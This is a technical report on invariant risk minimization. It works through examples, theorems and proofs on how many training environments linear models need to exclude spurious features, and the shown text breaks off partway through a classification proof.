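# How Many Training Environments Linear Invariance Learning Needs to Exclude Spurious Features

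## Training environments, spurious features and the invariance objective

Invariance learning is a family of machine learning methods that train on data from several sources, called environments, and keep only the input features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The label is the quantity to predict, such as the animal in a photograph or the result of a biopsy. An environment might be a hospital, a country, or a set of experimental conditions. Environments share the mechanism of interest but differ in other respects. The aim is out-of-distribution generalization, which means that the predictor keeps working in environments that supplied no training data. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the usual theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

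An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. A spurious feature also predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label varies between environments and may vanish or reverse in a new one. Linear models have a fairly sharp threshold for telling the two apart. They need more environments than there are spurious dimensions, and the environments must differ in enough independent ways.

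The idea is older than its use in deep learning. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, credits Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen with turning it in 2016 into a statistical procedure that looks for the causes of a variable by checking which relationships stay the same across environments. Most later theory examines a version called invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

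### Cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues start from a thought experiment about a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures happen to show green pastures, and most of the camel pictures show deserts. The network reaches low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

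Now suppose the pictures come in two batches from two countries, with 80% of the cows in green pastures in the first batch and 90% in the second. A cow's shape is related to the label "cow" in the same way in both batches. The green background is also strongly related to the label, but to a different degree in each batch. That difference is the evidence in the data that the background is dispensable, and pooling the batches discards it. Pooling is standard practice. For example, MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, was shuffled so that its training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers, which lost the information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

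Several batches of data help only if they differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help distinguish spurious features from invariant ones. Splitting a dataset on an arbitrary variable produces differences, but it can also create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relation the learner is meant to find.

The same problem can affect the goals that AI systems learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained game-playing agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents still ran to the end and mostly ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count spurious correlations in image classification as cases of this failure.

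### A worked example with three variables

Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. Three equations generate the data:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The first number in each bracket is the mean and the second is the variance. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The task is to predict Y with the linear rule α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ that minimizes the squared error. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

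Regressing Y on the cause X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever the size of the noise, because Y is X₁ plus independent noise. Regressing Y on the effect X₂ alone gives the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), or σ²/(σ² + ½), and so depends on σ². With both variables, X₂ − X₁ equals the noise in Y plus independent noise of variance 1, so the best estimate of the noise in Y is σ²/(σ² + 1) times that difference. Adding this estimate to X₁ gives the coefficients in the last two rows of the table.

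| Regression | Coefficient | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | α₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | α₂ = σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | α₁ = 1/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| X₁ and X₂ | α₂ = σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. It also predicts worst in training, with a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while both regressions that use X₂ have errors just under 1.

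Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, therefore goes for X₂. Write R_e(f) for the risk of a predictor f in environment e, meaning its average loss on data from that environment, and E for the number of training environments. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM is

minimize over f: (1/E) Σ_e R_e(f)

The objective is to find the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled data. In Example 1, every variance and covariance is a linear function of σ², so pooling the two environments gives the same predictor as a single environment with σ² = 15. Its coefficients are 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, and its average error is 0.94.

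The ERM rule can make large errors in a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow new environments to change the equations for X₁ and X₂ in any way, and to change the noise in Y within a finite range. In one of their cases, X₂ is fixed at 10⁶. The ERM rule then predicts a value near 937,500 for a Y that is typically within a few units of zero. The rule with coefficients 1 and 0 predicts as well as before, and it is the only linear rule in this example whose worst error over all allowed environments is finite.

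Minimizing the error in the worst training environment does not fix ERM's reliance on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. In Example 1, any weighted average of the two environments behaves like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on X₂ stays between 0.909 and 0.952. Another family of methods looks for features with the same distribution in every environment. These methods would reject X₁, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, even though only the relation between feature and label has to be constant.

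### Invariant risk minimization

IRM splits the predictor in two. A featurizer Φ maps the input to a representation, and a classifier w, a linear rule in everything that follows, maps the representation to a prediction. (The literature says "classifier" even when the task is regression, and many papers write β for w.) The objective is

minimize over Φ and w: (1/E) Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e

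The first line is the ERM objective, and the second is the invariance constraint. The constraint requires that, with the representation Φ fixed, w is an optimal classifier for each training environment on its own. A pair (Φ, w) is feasible if it satisfies the constraint in all training environments. For squared error and cross-entropy loss, with no restriction on the classifier, the constraint means that the expected label given the value of the representation is the same in every environment.

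In Example 1, a featurizer that outputs X₁ is feasible because the best coefficient on it is 1 in both environments. A featurizer that outputs X₂ is infeasible because the best coefficient differs between environments (0.952 and 0.976), and one that outputs both variables is infeasible for the same reason. A featurizer that outputs zero is feasible, since every classifier on top of it performs equally well, but it is useless for prediction. The objective therefore needs the loss as well as the constraint.

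That leaves the blends, predictors of the form aX₁ + bX₂ in which a little of the effect might slip through. Arjovsky and colleagues have a theorem that settles them. For convex losses, a linear predictor v can come from a feasible pair exactly when v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment. The condition has a plain meaning: multiplying all the predictions by a common factor, slightly above or below 1, does not reduce the loss anywhere. For Example 1 it becomes

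σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

With one environment, σ² is a single number and the solutions (a, b) form an ellipse. The ellipse contains both the invariant rule (1, 0) and the ordinary regression on both variables. The regression has the lower loss, so IRM with one environment is the same as ERM. With two environments, the equation has to hold at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Its left side is a straight line as a function of σ², so if it is zero at two points it is zero everywhere. This gives b² = 0 and then a² = a, which leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their summed errors are 60 and 30, so IRM selects the invariant rule.

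### IRMv1

The IRM problem is hard to solve because its constraint nests a separate minimization for each environment inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, and the way they derived it explains its unusual form.

The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the classifier that is best in environment e. It breaks down in Example 1. Let the featurizer output X₁ and c·X₂, and shrink c towards zero. The best classifier makes up for the shrinking by putting an ever larger coefficient on the second output, so the distance grows without limit and then drops abruptly at c = 0, which is the solution the method is looking for. The gradient of the loss behaves better. It is zero when w is optimal and changes smoothly otherwise. One more trick remains. Any change to w can move into Φ instead, so w can stay at the number 1 while Φ does all the learning.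 The result is IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself. The penalty is the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to the scale of the predictions, and λ sets the weight on invariance relative to accuracy. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM.

In Example 1, the ERM rule has a summed loss of 1.875 and a summed squared gradient of about 0.69, while the invariant rule has a loss of 30 and a gradient of zero. The ERM rule therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective value than the invariant rule for any λ below about 41. The minimum of IRMv1 approaches the IRM solution only slowly as λ grows, and at λ = 1,000,000 it still puts a weight of roughly 0.03 on X₂.

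*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the linear form of IRM, including IRMv1, can miss natural invariances on very simple problems close to the ones that motivated IRM, and can generalize worse than ERM. It attributes these failures to the difference between a linear classifier and the unrestricted classifier in the full IRM formulation. Results about the exact IRM constraint therefore do not automatically carry over to a network trained with IRMv1. The paper adds that IRM is extremely fragile to sampling. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 IRM paper, now describes the empirical evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited.

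### The linear-Gaussian classification model

Example 1 has one spurious dimension. To count environments against spurious dimensions one needs a model in which both numbers can vary, and the usual choice comes from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, two groups of hidden features follow Gaussian distributions:

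z_c ~ Gaussian(y·μ_c, σ_c² I), with d_c dimensions

z_e ~ Gaussian(y·μ_e, σ_e² I), with d_s dimensions

The identity matrix I means that the features within a group are independent of each other given the label and share one variance. The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² of the invariant features z_c are the same in every environment, while the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the spurious features z_e depend on the environment e. The learner receives only an input x of dimension d, which is a linear mixture of the two groups. The mixing is the same in every environment and loses no information, so in principle a linear map can undo it. Each environment supplies unlimited data, which separates the effect of the number of environments from that of the number of samples.

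Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" and speak of environmental features. In their model the label produces z_e, so the correlation between the two is genuine but unstable. This report uses "spurious" more broadly, for any feature whose relation to the label changes between environments.

One formula does most of the work in this model. Take a single Gaussian feature z with mean +m when y = +1, mean −m when y = −1, and variance s² in both cases. The log-odds of the label given z are the log of the ratio of the two densities, plus a constant for how common each label is:

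[(z + m)² − (z − m)²] / (2s²) + log(η/(1 − η)) = (2m/s²)·z + log(η/(1 − η))

Logistic regression fits the log-odds with a linear function, so the optimal coefficient on z is 2m/s². For several independent features with a common variance, the coefficient vector is 2μ/σ².

The invariant features thus have the coefficients 2μ_c/σ_c² in every environment. A spurious feature with m = 1 and s² = 1 in one environment, and m = 3 and s² = 1 in another, has coefficients 2 and 6, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If its variance in the second environment were 3 instead, its coefficient would be 2 in both. The feature would then pass the IRM test even though its distribution changes, because the constraint depends only on the ratio of mean to variance. Spurious solutions, which are feasible predictors that still rely on spurious features, exploit such matching ratios, and a learner can often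 create a match by combining several spurious features into one.

The target in this model is the optimal invariant predictor, whose featurizer recovers exactly z_c and whose classifier has coefficients 2μ_c/σ_c² and intercept log(η/(1 − η)). It must use all the invariant features, so a featurizer that outputs nothing does not qualify. The most accurate predictor for any one environment would also use z_e. Excluding z_e lowers training accuracy somewhat but gives the lowest possible worst-case risk when μ_e and σ_e² can change arbitrarily. Because the mixing is linear, every linear featurizer has the form Az_c + Bz_e for some matrices A and B, and it excludes the spurious features exactly when B = 0.

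### Why the number of environments matters

Arjovsky and colleagues offer the intuition that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the space of invariant solutions, provided the environments are in general position, meaning they are not linearly degenerate. In Example 1, the first environment reduced the plane of possible rules to a curve, and the second reduced the curve to two points.

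In the Gaussian model, suppose a learner blends the spurious features into one, using a vector of weights p. The blend has mean y·(p·μ_e) and variance ‖p‖²σ_e², so its optimal coefficient is 2(p·μ_e)/(‖p‖²σ_e²). To pass the IRM test, this coefficient must be the same in every environment, which means that p·μ_e = t·σ_e² for one shared number t. Each environment therefore contributes one linear equation in d_s + 1 unknowns, the number t and the d_s entries of p. Some nonzero blend always solves these equations when there are at most d_s environments, but none does when there are d_s + 1 environments in general position. This argument is only a heuristic, since it considers one blend at a time and leaves out mixtures of spurious with invariant features, but it gives the right number. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the environments, solving the IRM objective exactly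 yields the optimal invariant predictor when E > d_s and some other predictor, one that uses spurious features, when E ≤ d_s.

A method's environment complexity is the number of training environments it needs to recover the optimal invariant predictor when each environment has unlimited data. This number may be very large for realistic data. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex, high-dimensional data to have far more spurious dimensions than invariant ones, and fewer training environments than dimensions of either kind.

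Even many environments may not be enough to exclude the spurious features, because their equations must differ. A second environment with the same μ_e and σ_e² as the first only repeats its equation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue, for a related linear-Gaussian model, that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. When the average behaviour of the spurious features is the same in every environment, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Their theory also predicts that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

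## Proof of sufficiency for linear regression: environments in general position

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem about linear regression based on the idea that each environment removes one degree of freedom. They started from a 2016 theorem of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, whose procedure recovers the invariant relation if the data are Gaussian, follow linear structural equations and come from certain types of intervention. Theorem 9 of the IRM paper requires none of these three conditions, but the number of environments it requires grows with d, the dimension of the whole input, and not only with d_s, the number of spurious dimensions.

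### The data model

As in the Gaussian classification model, there are invariant features z_c with d_c dimensions and spurious features z_e with d_s dimensions. In every environment,

Y = γ·z_c + ε

x = S(z_c, z_e)

Here γ is a vector of d_c coefficients, and ε is mean-zero noise independent of z_c. The d × (d_c + d_s) matrix S mixes the two groups of features into the input x. Both γ and S are the same in all environments. The learner does not observe z_c directly, but some matrix S̃ must satisfy S̃x = z_c, so that z_c can be recovered from the input.

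Nearly everything else may change from one environment to the next: the distribution of z_c, the size of the noise ε in Y, and the way z_e depends on z_c and ε. The dependence on ε is the problem, because it gives z_e information about Y that z_c lacks, so ordinary regression puts weight on z_e. In Example 1, z_c is X₁, z_e is X₂, γ is 1, and S is the identity matrix.

The predictor to recover is v* = S̃ᵀγ, because v*·x = γ·S̃x = γ·z_c. This is the optimal invariant predictor for regression.

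### The condition and the proof

For squared error, two averages capture how environment e bears on the choice of a linear predictor. M_e is the average of xxᵀ, a d × d matrix of second moments (covariances, if the inputs have mean zero). The vector b_e is the average of xε, and it is zero if the spurious features are uncorrelated with the noise. For any predictor v, define the residual vector

q_e = M_e(v − v*) − b_e

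This is the average of the input times the prediction error v·x − Y, which is half the gradient of the squared error at v.

Let Φ be a featurizer of rank r, so its outputs contain r linearly independent combinations of the inputs. With a classifier w on top, the predictor is v = Φᵀw. For fixed Φ, the classifier is optimal in environment e exactly when the prediction error has no linear relation to any output of Φ, that is, when Φq_e = 0. The residual vector q_e must therefore lie in the null space of Φ, the set of vectors that Φ maps to zero, which has d − r dimensions.

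Assumption 8 of the paper defines when environments are different enough. They lie in linear general position of degree r if

E > d − r + d/r

and if, for every nonzero vector u, the E vectors M_e u − b_e span more than d − r dimensions. The vector u stands for a possible mistake, v − v*. Whatever the mistake, the residual vectors of the different environments have to point in enough independent directions.

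Theorem 9 says that if the training environments meet this condition, a featurizer of rank r with classifier w is feasible in the training environments exactly when it gives an invariant predictor in all environments that the model allows. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that Φ and w are feasible but that v = Φᵀw differs from v*. Then u = v − v* is not zero.
2. By Assumption 8, the residual vectors q_e span more than d − r dimensions.
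3. By feasibility, every q_e lies in the null space of Φ, which has only d − r dimensions. They cannot all fit, so v must equal v*.

The result covers environments far outside the range of the training data. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) adds that training inputs from a bounded region can satisfy the condition. Dividing M_e and b_e by the same positive number changes the length of the residual vectors but not their direction, so the dimension of their span stays the same. The predictor extends beyond the training region because the relation is assumed to be linear.

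### Why a higher rank needs fewer environments

For an input with d = 20 dimensions, the smallest sufficient number of training environments is one more than the threshold, because the inequality is strict.

| Rank r of the featurizer | Dimensions of the null space, d − r | Threshold, d − r + d/r | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 18 | 28 | 29 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
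| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A rank-1 featurizer keeps one combination of the 20 inputs and discards the other 19 dimensions. The residual vectors of a wrong predictor can all fit into those 19 dimensions unless there are very many vectors. A rank-10 featurizer discards only 10 dimensions, so fewer vectors are needed to rule out the predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues find this encouraging, since a higher-rank featurizer also destroys less information.

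Raising the rank reduces the number of environments needed, but the rank can't be too high, because v* must also be feasible. At v = v* the error u is zero and the residual vectors are −b_e. Only the spurious features contribute to b_e, so these vectors span at most d_s dimensions, and exactly d_s once there are d_s sufficiently different environments. The featurizer's null space must contain them, so v* is then feasible only up to rank d − d_s. In the last row of the table, where the rank is 20, the null space contains only the zero vector. If any spurious feature is correlated with the noise, no featurizer of that rank gives v*. With two environments in general position, no featurizer of that rank is feasible, so the theorem holds only vacuously.

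The smallest useful number of environments therefore comes from rank d − d_s. If d = d_c + d_s, this rank is d_c, and the condition becomes E > d_s + 1 + d_s/d_c. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the right-hand side as d_s + d_s/d_c, which is one too low. With 5 invariant and 95 spurious dimensions, the condition requires at least 116 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound for classification, which depends only on the number of spurious dimensions, requires at least 96.

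### Why degenerate environments are rare

Assumption 8 is useful only if environments often meet it. Theorem 10 shows that, for any fixed vectors b_e and enough environments to satisfy the inequality, the combinations of matrices M_e that violate the span condition have measure zero. Matrices drawn at random from any continuous distribution therefore satisfy the condition with probability one.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Let the vectors M_e u − b_e be the rows of an E × d matrix. As u varies, this matrix traces out an affine subspace of at most d dimensions. The bad matrices are those of rank d − r or less. A matrix of rank k must satisfy (E − k)(d − k) independent equations, which comes to r(E − d + r) when k = d − r. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1 must satisfy one equation, that its determinant is zero.

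Two sets in a large space usually miss each other if their dimensions are small enough, as two lines drawn at random in a room do. Here the surface misses the bad matrices if they satisfy more than d equations:

r(E − d + r) > d, which rearranges to E > d − r + d/r

This explains the term d/r. For one particular mistake u, d − r + 1 environments could be enough to produce more linearly independent vectors than the null space can contain. The rest of the bound is needed to rule out every mistake at once.

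It remains to show that the surface and the bad matrices are not aligned by coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues show that for any nonzero u and any target vector, some symmetric matrix sends u to the target. Small changes to the matrices M_e can therefore move each row in any direction, separately for each environment. Thom's transversality theorem, a standard result in differential topology, then rules out such an alignment for almost all choices of the M_e. The argument fails at u = 0, where changing M_e has no effect, but u = 0 is the correct answer and does not need to be excluded.

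### Which predictor the objective returns

Theorem 9 applies to featurizers of a given rank, but IRM selects the feasible predictor with the lowest loss, whatever its rank. Rosenfeld and colleagues' first criticism is that Arjovsky and colleagues have no result linking the rank of Φ to the objective, so their theorem motivates the objective but guarantees nothing about its solution.

Under Theorem 4 of the IRM paper, which is used to solve Example 1, v is feasible exactly when v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment. If v is feasible, then v = Φᵀw for some w that is optimal in every environment. Optimality gives Φ∇R_e(v) = 0, so v·∇R_e(v) = w·Φ∇R_e(v) = 0. Conversely, suppose v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment, and let Φ have the single row v and w = 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is then v·∇R_e(v) = 0, so w is a minimum in every environment because the loss is convex.

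So every nonzero feasible predictor v has a rank-1 featurizer. Some also have higher-rank featurizers, whose null spaces must be orthogonal to v and contain all the gradients ∇R_e(v). If the gradients span k dimensions, the highest possible rank is d − k.

For squared error, the condition for environment e describes the surface of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in the d-dimensional space of predictors. The surface passes through the zero predictor, v*, and the ordinary regression solution for that environment. Its centre lies halfway between zero and the regression solution. A predictor is feasible if it lies on the ellipsoids of all environments. In Example 1, the ellipsoids are the two ellipses that share only the points (0, 0) and (1, 0). The predictor halfway between these points is not feasible, because doubling its predictions would reduce the loss. Such a feasible set is not convex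 and can consist of separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result of the optimization therefore depends on where it starts.

The rank-1 row of the table is enough to determine what the objective returns. If the environments are in general position of degree 1, every feasible predictor with a nonzero featurizer equals v*, and v* has a lower loss than predicting zero. For d = 20 this takes 40 environments. Counting the ellipsoid equations directly gives a smaller number. There are E equations in d unknowns, and the transversality argument also applies to them, so for almost all matrices M_e, d + 1 environments leave only the zero predictor and v*. For d = 20 that is 21 environments. Assumption 8 is stricter than necessary because it requires the residual vectors to span the whole space, when it is enough that at least one of them is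 not orthogonal to v.

In contrast, the criticism is strong for the higher-rank rows. If E < d, then for almost all matrices M_e the ellipsoids meet in a (d − E)-dimensional surface through v*. Unless the b_e sum to zero, the training loss decreases from v* in some direction along this surface, so some feasible predictor has a lower loss than v*. Since v* is the best predictor that uses only z_c, that predictor must use spurious features. For example, with 20 inputs, 10 of them spurious, and 13 environments in general position, every feasible featurizer of rank 10 gives v* by Theorem 9, but the IRM objective still selects a lower-rank solution that uses spurious features.

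Even with more environments than spurious dimensions, the IRM objective can select a predictor that uses a spurious feature, as in the following example with three inputs. Let Y be the sum of two independent invariant features and noise ε of variance 1, and let the one spurious feature be ε plus some extra noise. In the first environment, both invariant features and the extra noise have variance 1. In the second, the variances of the second invariant feature and the extra noise rise to 2. The predictor with coefficients of about 1.178 and 0.9 on the invariant features and 0.3 on the spurious one satisfies the IRM constraint in both environments. Its mean squared errors are 0.62 and 0.72, while the optimal invariant predictor, with coefficients 1, 1 and 0, has an error of 1 in both.

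These failures concern a linear classifier on a linear featurizer. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) allows the featurizer to be any continuous function and proves that the solution of the IRM objective attains the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, without assuming linear structural equations or Gaussian data.

### Cases where far fewer environments are enough

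Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem gives no lower bound. It shows that a certain number of environments is enough, but not that learning must fail with fewer. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), contains a theorem for one family of such problems. A hidden discrete cause determines a binary label, apart from some random flips. The label determines a hidden binary effect, again with random flips, whose probability depends on the environment. The input is an unknown but invertible function of the cause and the effect. For almost every pair of flip probabilities, two environments are enough to ensure that any invariant representation discards the effect, however flexible the featurizer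 is.

This is possible partly because the invariance is stronger than in the linear theorem: the expected label given the representation must agree between environments, not just the best linear classifier. There is also only one binary spurious variable, so even a rule that counts spurious dimensions would require no more than two environments. The theorem is good evidence that a complex featurizer need not raise the number of environments needed, but it is not evidence that two environments can deal with many spurious features.

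### Inputs with many dimensions

The bound grows with d, which is very large in many applications. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of images, which occupy a low-dimensional set inside a space with one dimension per pixel. A useful featurizer then has a rank far below d, so the theorem requires on the order of d environments, a requirement they call extreme.

In the linear model, if d is larger than d_c + d_s, there are nonzero vectors u with Sᵀu = 0, and M_e u is zero in every environment for any such u. The vectors M_e u − b_e then equal −b_e and span at most d_s dimensions, so Assumption 8 fails for every rank up to d − d_s, no matter how many environments there are. This failure is harmless because adding u to a predictor does not change its predictions. Projecting the input onto the d_c + d_s directions in which the data vary removes the failure, and the bound then depends on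 the number of those directions instead of the number of pixels. No linear projection does this for images, because they are not linear mixtures of a few features.

Attempts to extend the theorem beyond linear models require more environments. The thesis has a version for nonlinear featurizers that needs roughly as many environments as the featurizer has parameters, divided by the dimension of its output. This version has no equivalent of Theorem 10, so nobody knows how often its general position condition holds. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where Y is a polynomial of degree p in the invariant features. It replaces the input with all products of up to p of its coordinates and applies the linear argument, so the number of environments grows like d to the power p. For d = 20 and p = 2, the expanded input has 420 coordinates.

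The thesis also compares IRM with a method that uses extra labels showing which data points share the same invariant features. For a causal graph with d variables, that method needs d + 1 matched data points, while IRM needs somewhat more than d environments, each with its own dataset.

### Environments that are almost degenerate

Theorem 10 excludes only exact degeneracy, so a collection of hospitals whose second moments differ in the sixth decimal place can satisfy Assumption 8. With unlimited data and exact optimization, those differences would be enough to exclude the spurious features. In practice, the learner has estimates of M_e and a penalty that is small instead of zero, so differences this small can't be distinguished from estimation and optimization error.

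Arjovsky and colleagues argue that IRM depends smoothly on the second moments of the environments, so approximately invariant data should give an approximately invariant predictor. The measure-zero result weakens this claim because it does not quantify how far the environments are from degeneracy, which determines how good the approximation is.

Ahuja and colleagues replace the span condition for rank 1 with a quantitative one. They define a matrix Q(u) whose columns are the residual vectors M_e u − b_e and require the smallest eigenvalue of Q(u)Q(u)ᵀ to stay above a fixed positive constant. A large smallest eigenvalue means that the vectors together have substantial components in every direction, which is stronger than not lying in a common plane. Given this condition and a lower bound on the size of the predictor, which excludes the zero solution, any predictor whose average squared gradient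 penalty is at most ε lies within √ε of v*.

The condition covers only mistakes with ‖u‖² of at least ε, and some such cutoff is unavoidable. As u shrinks to zero, the residual vectors approach −b_e, which span at most d_s dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue therefore falls towards zero near the right answer, however different the environments are, so small mistakes are the hardest to detect.

### Environments that share structure

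Theorem 10 lets the second-moment matrices vary freely, but in real environments they rarely do. For example, hospitals may use different scanners while the disease looks the same in all of them. A family of environments with something in common can lie entirely inside the set of measure zero where the theorem does not apply.

Example 1 is already such a family if only σ² changes. For a mistake u = (s, 0), the residual vectors are σ²(s, s − 1), which all lie on one line. General position of degree 1 requires them to span two dimensions, so it fails for any number of environments. The wrong featurizer 2X₁ − X₂ is then feasible, because it has zero covariance with Y for every σ² and its best coefficient is therefore always zero. In a new environment where, for example, X₁ and the noise in Y have different variances, its best coefficient is no longer zero, so it is not invariant. IRM still does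 not select it, because predicting zero has a higher loss than the invariant rule.

A more important family is one in which the invariant features have the same second moments in every environment, given by a matrix C, and are uncorrelated with the spurious features. This happens, for instance, if the spurious features respond only to the noise ε and the environments differ only in how strongly they respond. Let S be the identity, so that x is simply z_c followed by z_e. Write V_e for the second moments of the spurious features and a_e for the average of z_e times ε. The residual vector for a mistake u = (g, t), with g the part on the invariant features and t the part on the spurious ones, is

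(Cg, V_e t − a_e)

Now consider a mistake in the spurious features alone, so that g = 0. The first d_c entries of every residual vector are then zero, so the vectors span at most d_s dimensions, however many environments there are. Assumption 8 requires them to span more than d − r dimensions. Since d − r ≥ d_s whenever r ≤ d_c, the assumption fails for every rank up to and including d_c. It can hold at higher ranks, but v* is then infeasible once the b_e span d_s dimensions. Theorem 9 therefore gives no useful guarantee at any rank in this family.

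This can happen even when Φ uses no spurious feature. Suppose there are two uncorrelated invariant features and Φ outputs only the first. That feature's best coefficient is the same in every environment, so Φ is feasible. It has rank 1 and does not give v*, because it ignores the second invariant feature. If the assumption of Theorem 9 held, its proof would give v = v*, so the assumption must fail here. Excluding the spurious features is a weaker requirement than identifying v* from the constraint alone.

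The weaker demand can be met, as the ellipsoid equations show. For the predictor v = v* + u they become

(γ + g)·Cg + t·V_e t − a_e·t = 0

The first term is the same number in all environments. Each environment therefore gives one equation in the same d_s + 1 unknowns, which are this number and the d_s entries of t. For almost all V_e and a_e, d_s + 2 environments leave only t = 0, so every feasible predictor excludes spurious features. Several such predictors remain, including the one that uses a single invariant feature, and minimizing the training loss selects v* among them. With 10 invariant and 10 spurious dimensions, this takes 12 environments, compared with 21 when all the second moments vary freely.

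The three-input case fits the same pattern. Its spurious solution existed because the variance of the second invariant feature changed from 1 to 2. If the variance stays at 1 in both environments, subtracting one equation from the other leaves t² = 0, so two environments are enough to exclude the spurious feature. Variation in the invariant features, which Theorem 10 counts as helpful diversity, raises the number of environments that the objective needs.

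## Proof of sufficiency for linear-Gaussian classification

For classification in the linear-Gaussian model, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a bound that depends only on d_s, not on the full input dimension. Part 1 of their Theorem 5.1 applies to every linear featurizer Az_c + Bz_e, of any rank, that is feasible with a nonzero classifier. If E > d_s and the environments are not degenerate, then B = 0, so the featurizer does not use the spurious features. By Part 2, if E ≤ d_s, some feasible predictor uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor.

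The bound in part 1 is correct if the spurious features have the same variance in every environment. If the variances differ, the proof needs d_s + 2 environments, and with only d_s + 1 the IRM objective can select a spurious solution.

### One equation per environment

For several Gaussian features with means ±m and covariance matrix C, the best coefficient 2m/s² of the single-feature case becomes the vector 2C⁻¹m. In environment e, the outputs of the featurizer have mean Aμ_c + Bμ_e and covariance σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ. (If some outputs are redundant, the covariance has no inverse, and one drops the redundant outputs first.) A featurizer is feasible if a single classifier w is best in every environment, which means that

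(σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ) w = 2Aμ_c + 2Bμ_e

Now move everything that depends on the environment to the left:

σ_e² BBᵀw − 2Bμ_e = v, where v = 2Aμ_c − σ_c² AAᵀw

The vector v is the same in all environments, so the proof has to show that the left side differs between at least two environments unless B = 0.

### The short proof for equal variances

Suppose that σ_e² is the same in every environment. Then the term σ_e²BBᵀw is also the same, and subtracting the equations for two environments e and e′ leaves

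B(μ_e − μ_e′) = 0

B therefore sends every difference between two means to zero. If d_s + 1 of the means are affinely independent, their differences span all d_s dimensions, so B must be zero. Affine independence means two different points when d_s = 1, three points not on a line when d_s = 2, and four points not in a plane when d_s = 3.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar rank condition in their model, where the environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. The condition ensures that some difference between environments exposes every spurious component. They add that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has fewer dimensions. For example, in the equal-variance case, if the means of ten features differ between environments only along one direction, the nine perpendicular directions have the same relation to the label in every environment, leaving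 only one spurious dimension to exclude.

### The general proof, step by step

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the case of unequal variances in Lemma C.3, which has two non-degeneracy conditions. Both concern ways of writing one environment's mean as a linear combination of the others, μ_a = Σ_i α_i μ_i. Condition (9) is that the coefficients never sum to 1. Condition (10) is that the ratio

ρ_a = (σ_a² − Σ_i α_i σ_i²) / (1 − Σ_i α_i)

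differs between at least two environments. The proof then has five steps. Write g for the vector BBᵀw.

1. There are more than d_s means in a space of d_s dimensions, so at least one of them is a linear combination of the others, μ_a = Σ_i α_i μ_i.
2. By the feasibility equation, 2Bμ_i = σ_i²g − v in each environment. Taking the same combination of these equations gives σ_a²g − v = Σ_i α_i(σ_i²g − v), which rearranges to (σ_a² − Σ_i α_iσ_i²) g = (1 − Σ_i α_i) v.
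3. By condition (9), the factor in front of v is not zero. Dividing by it gives ρ_a g = v.
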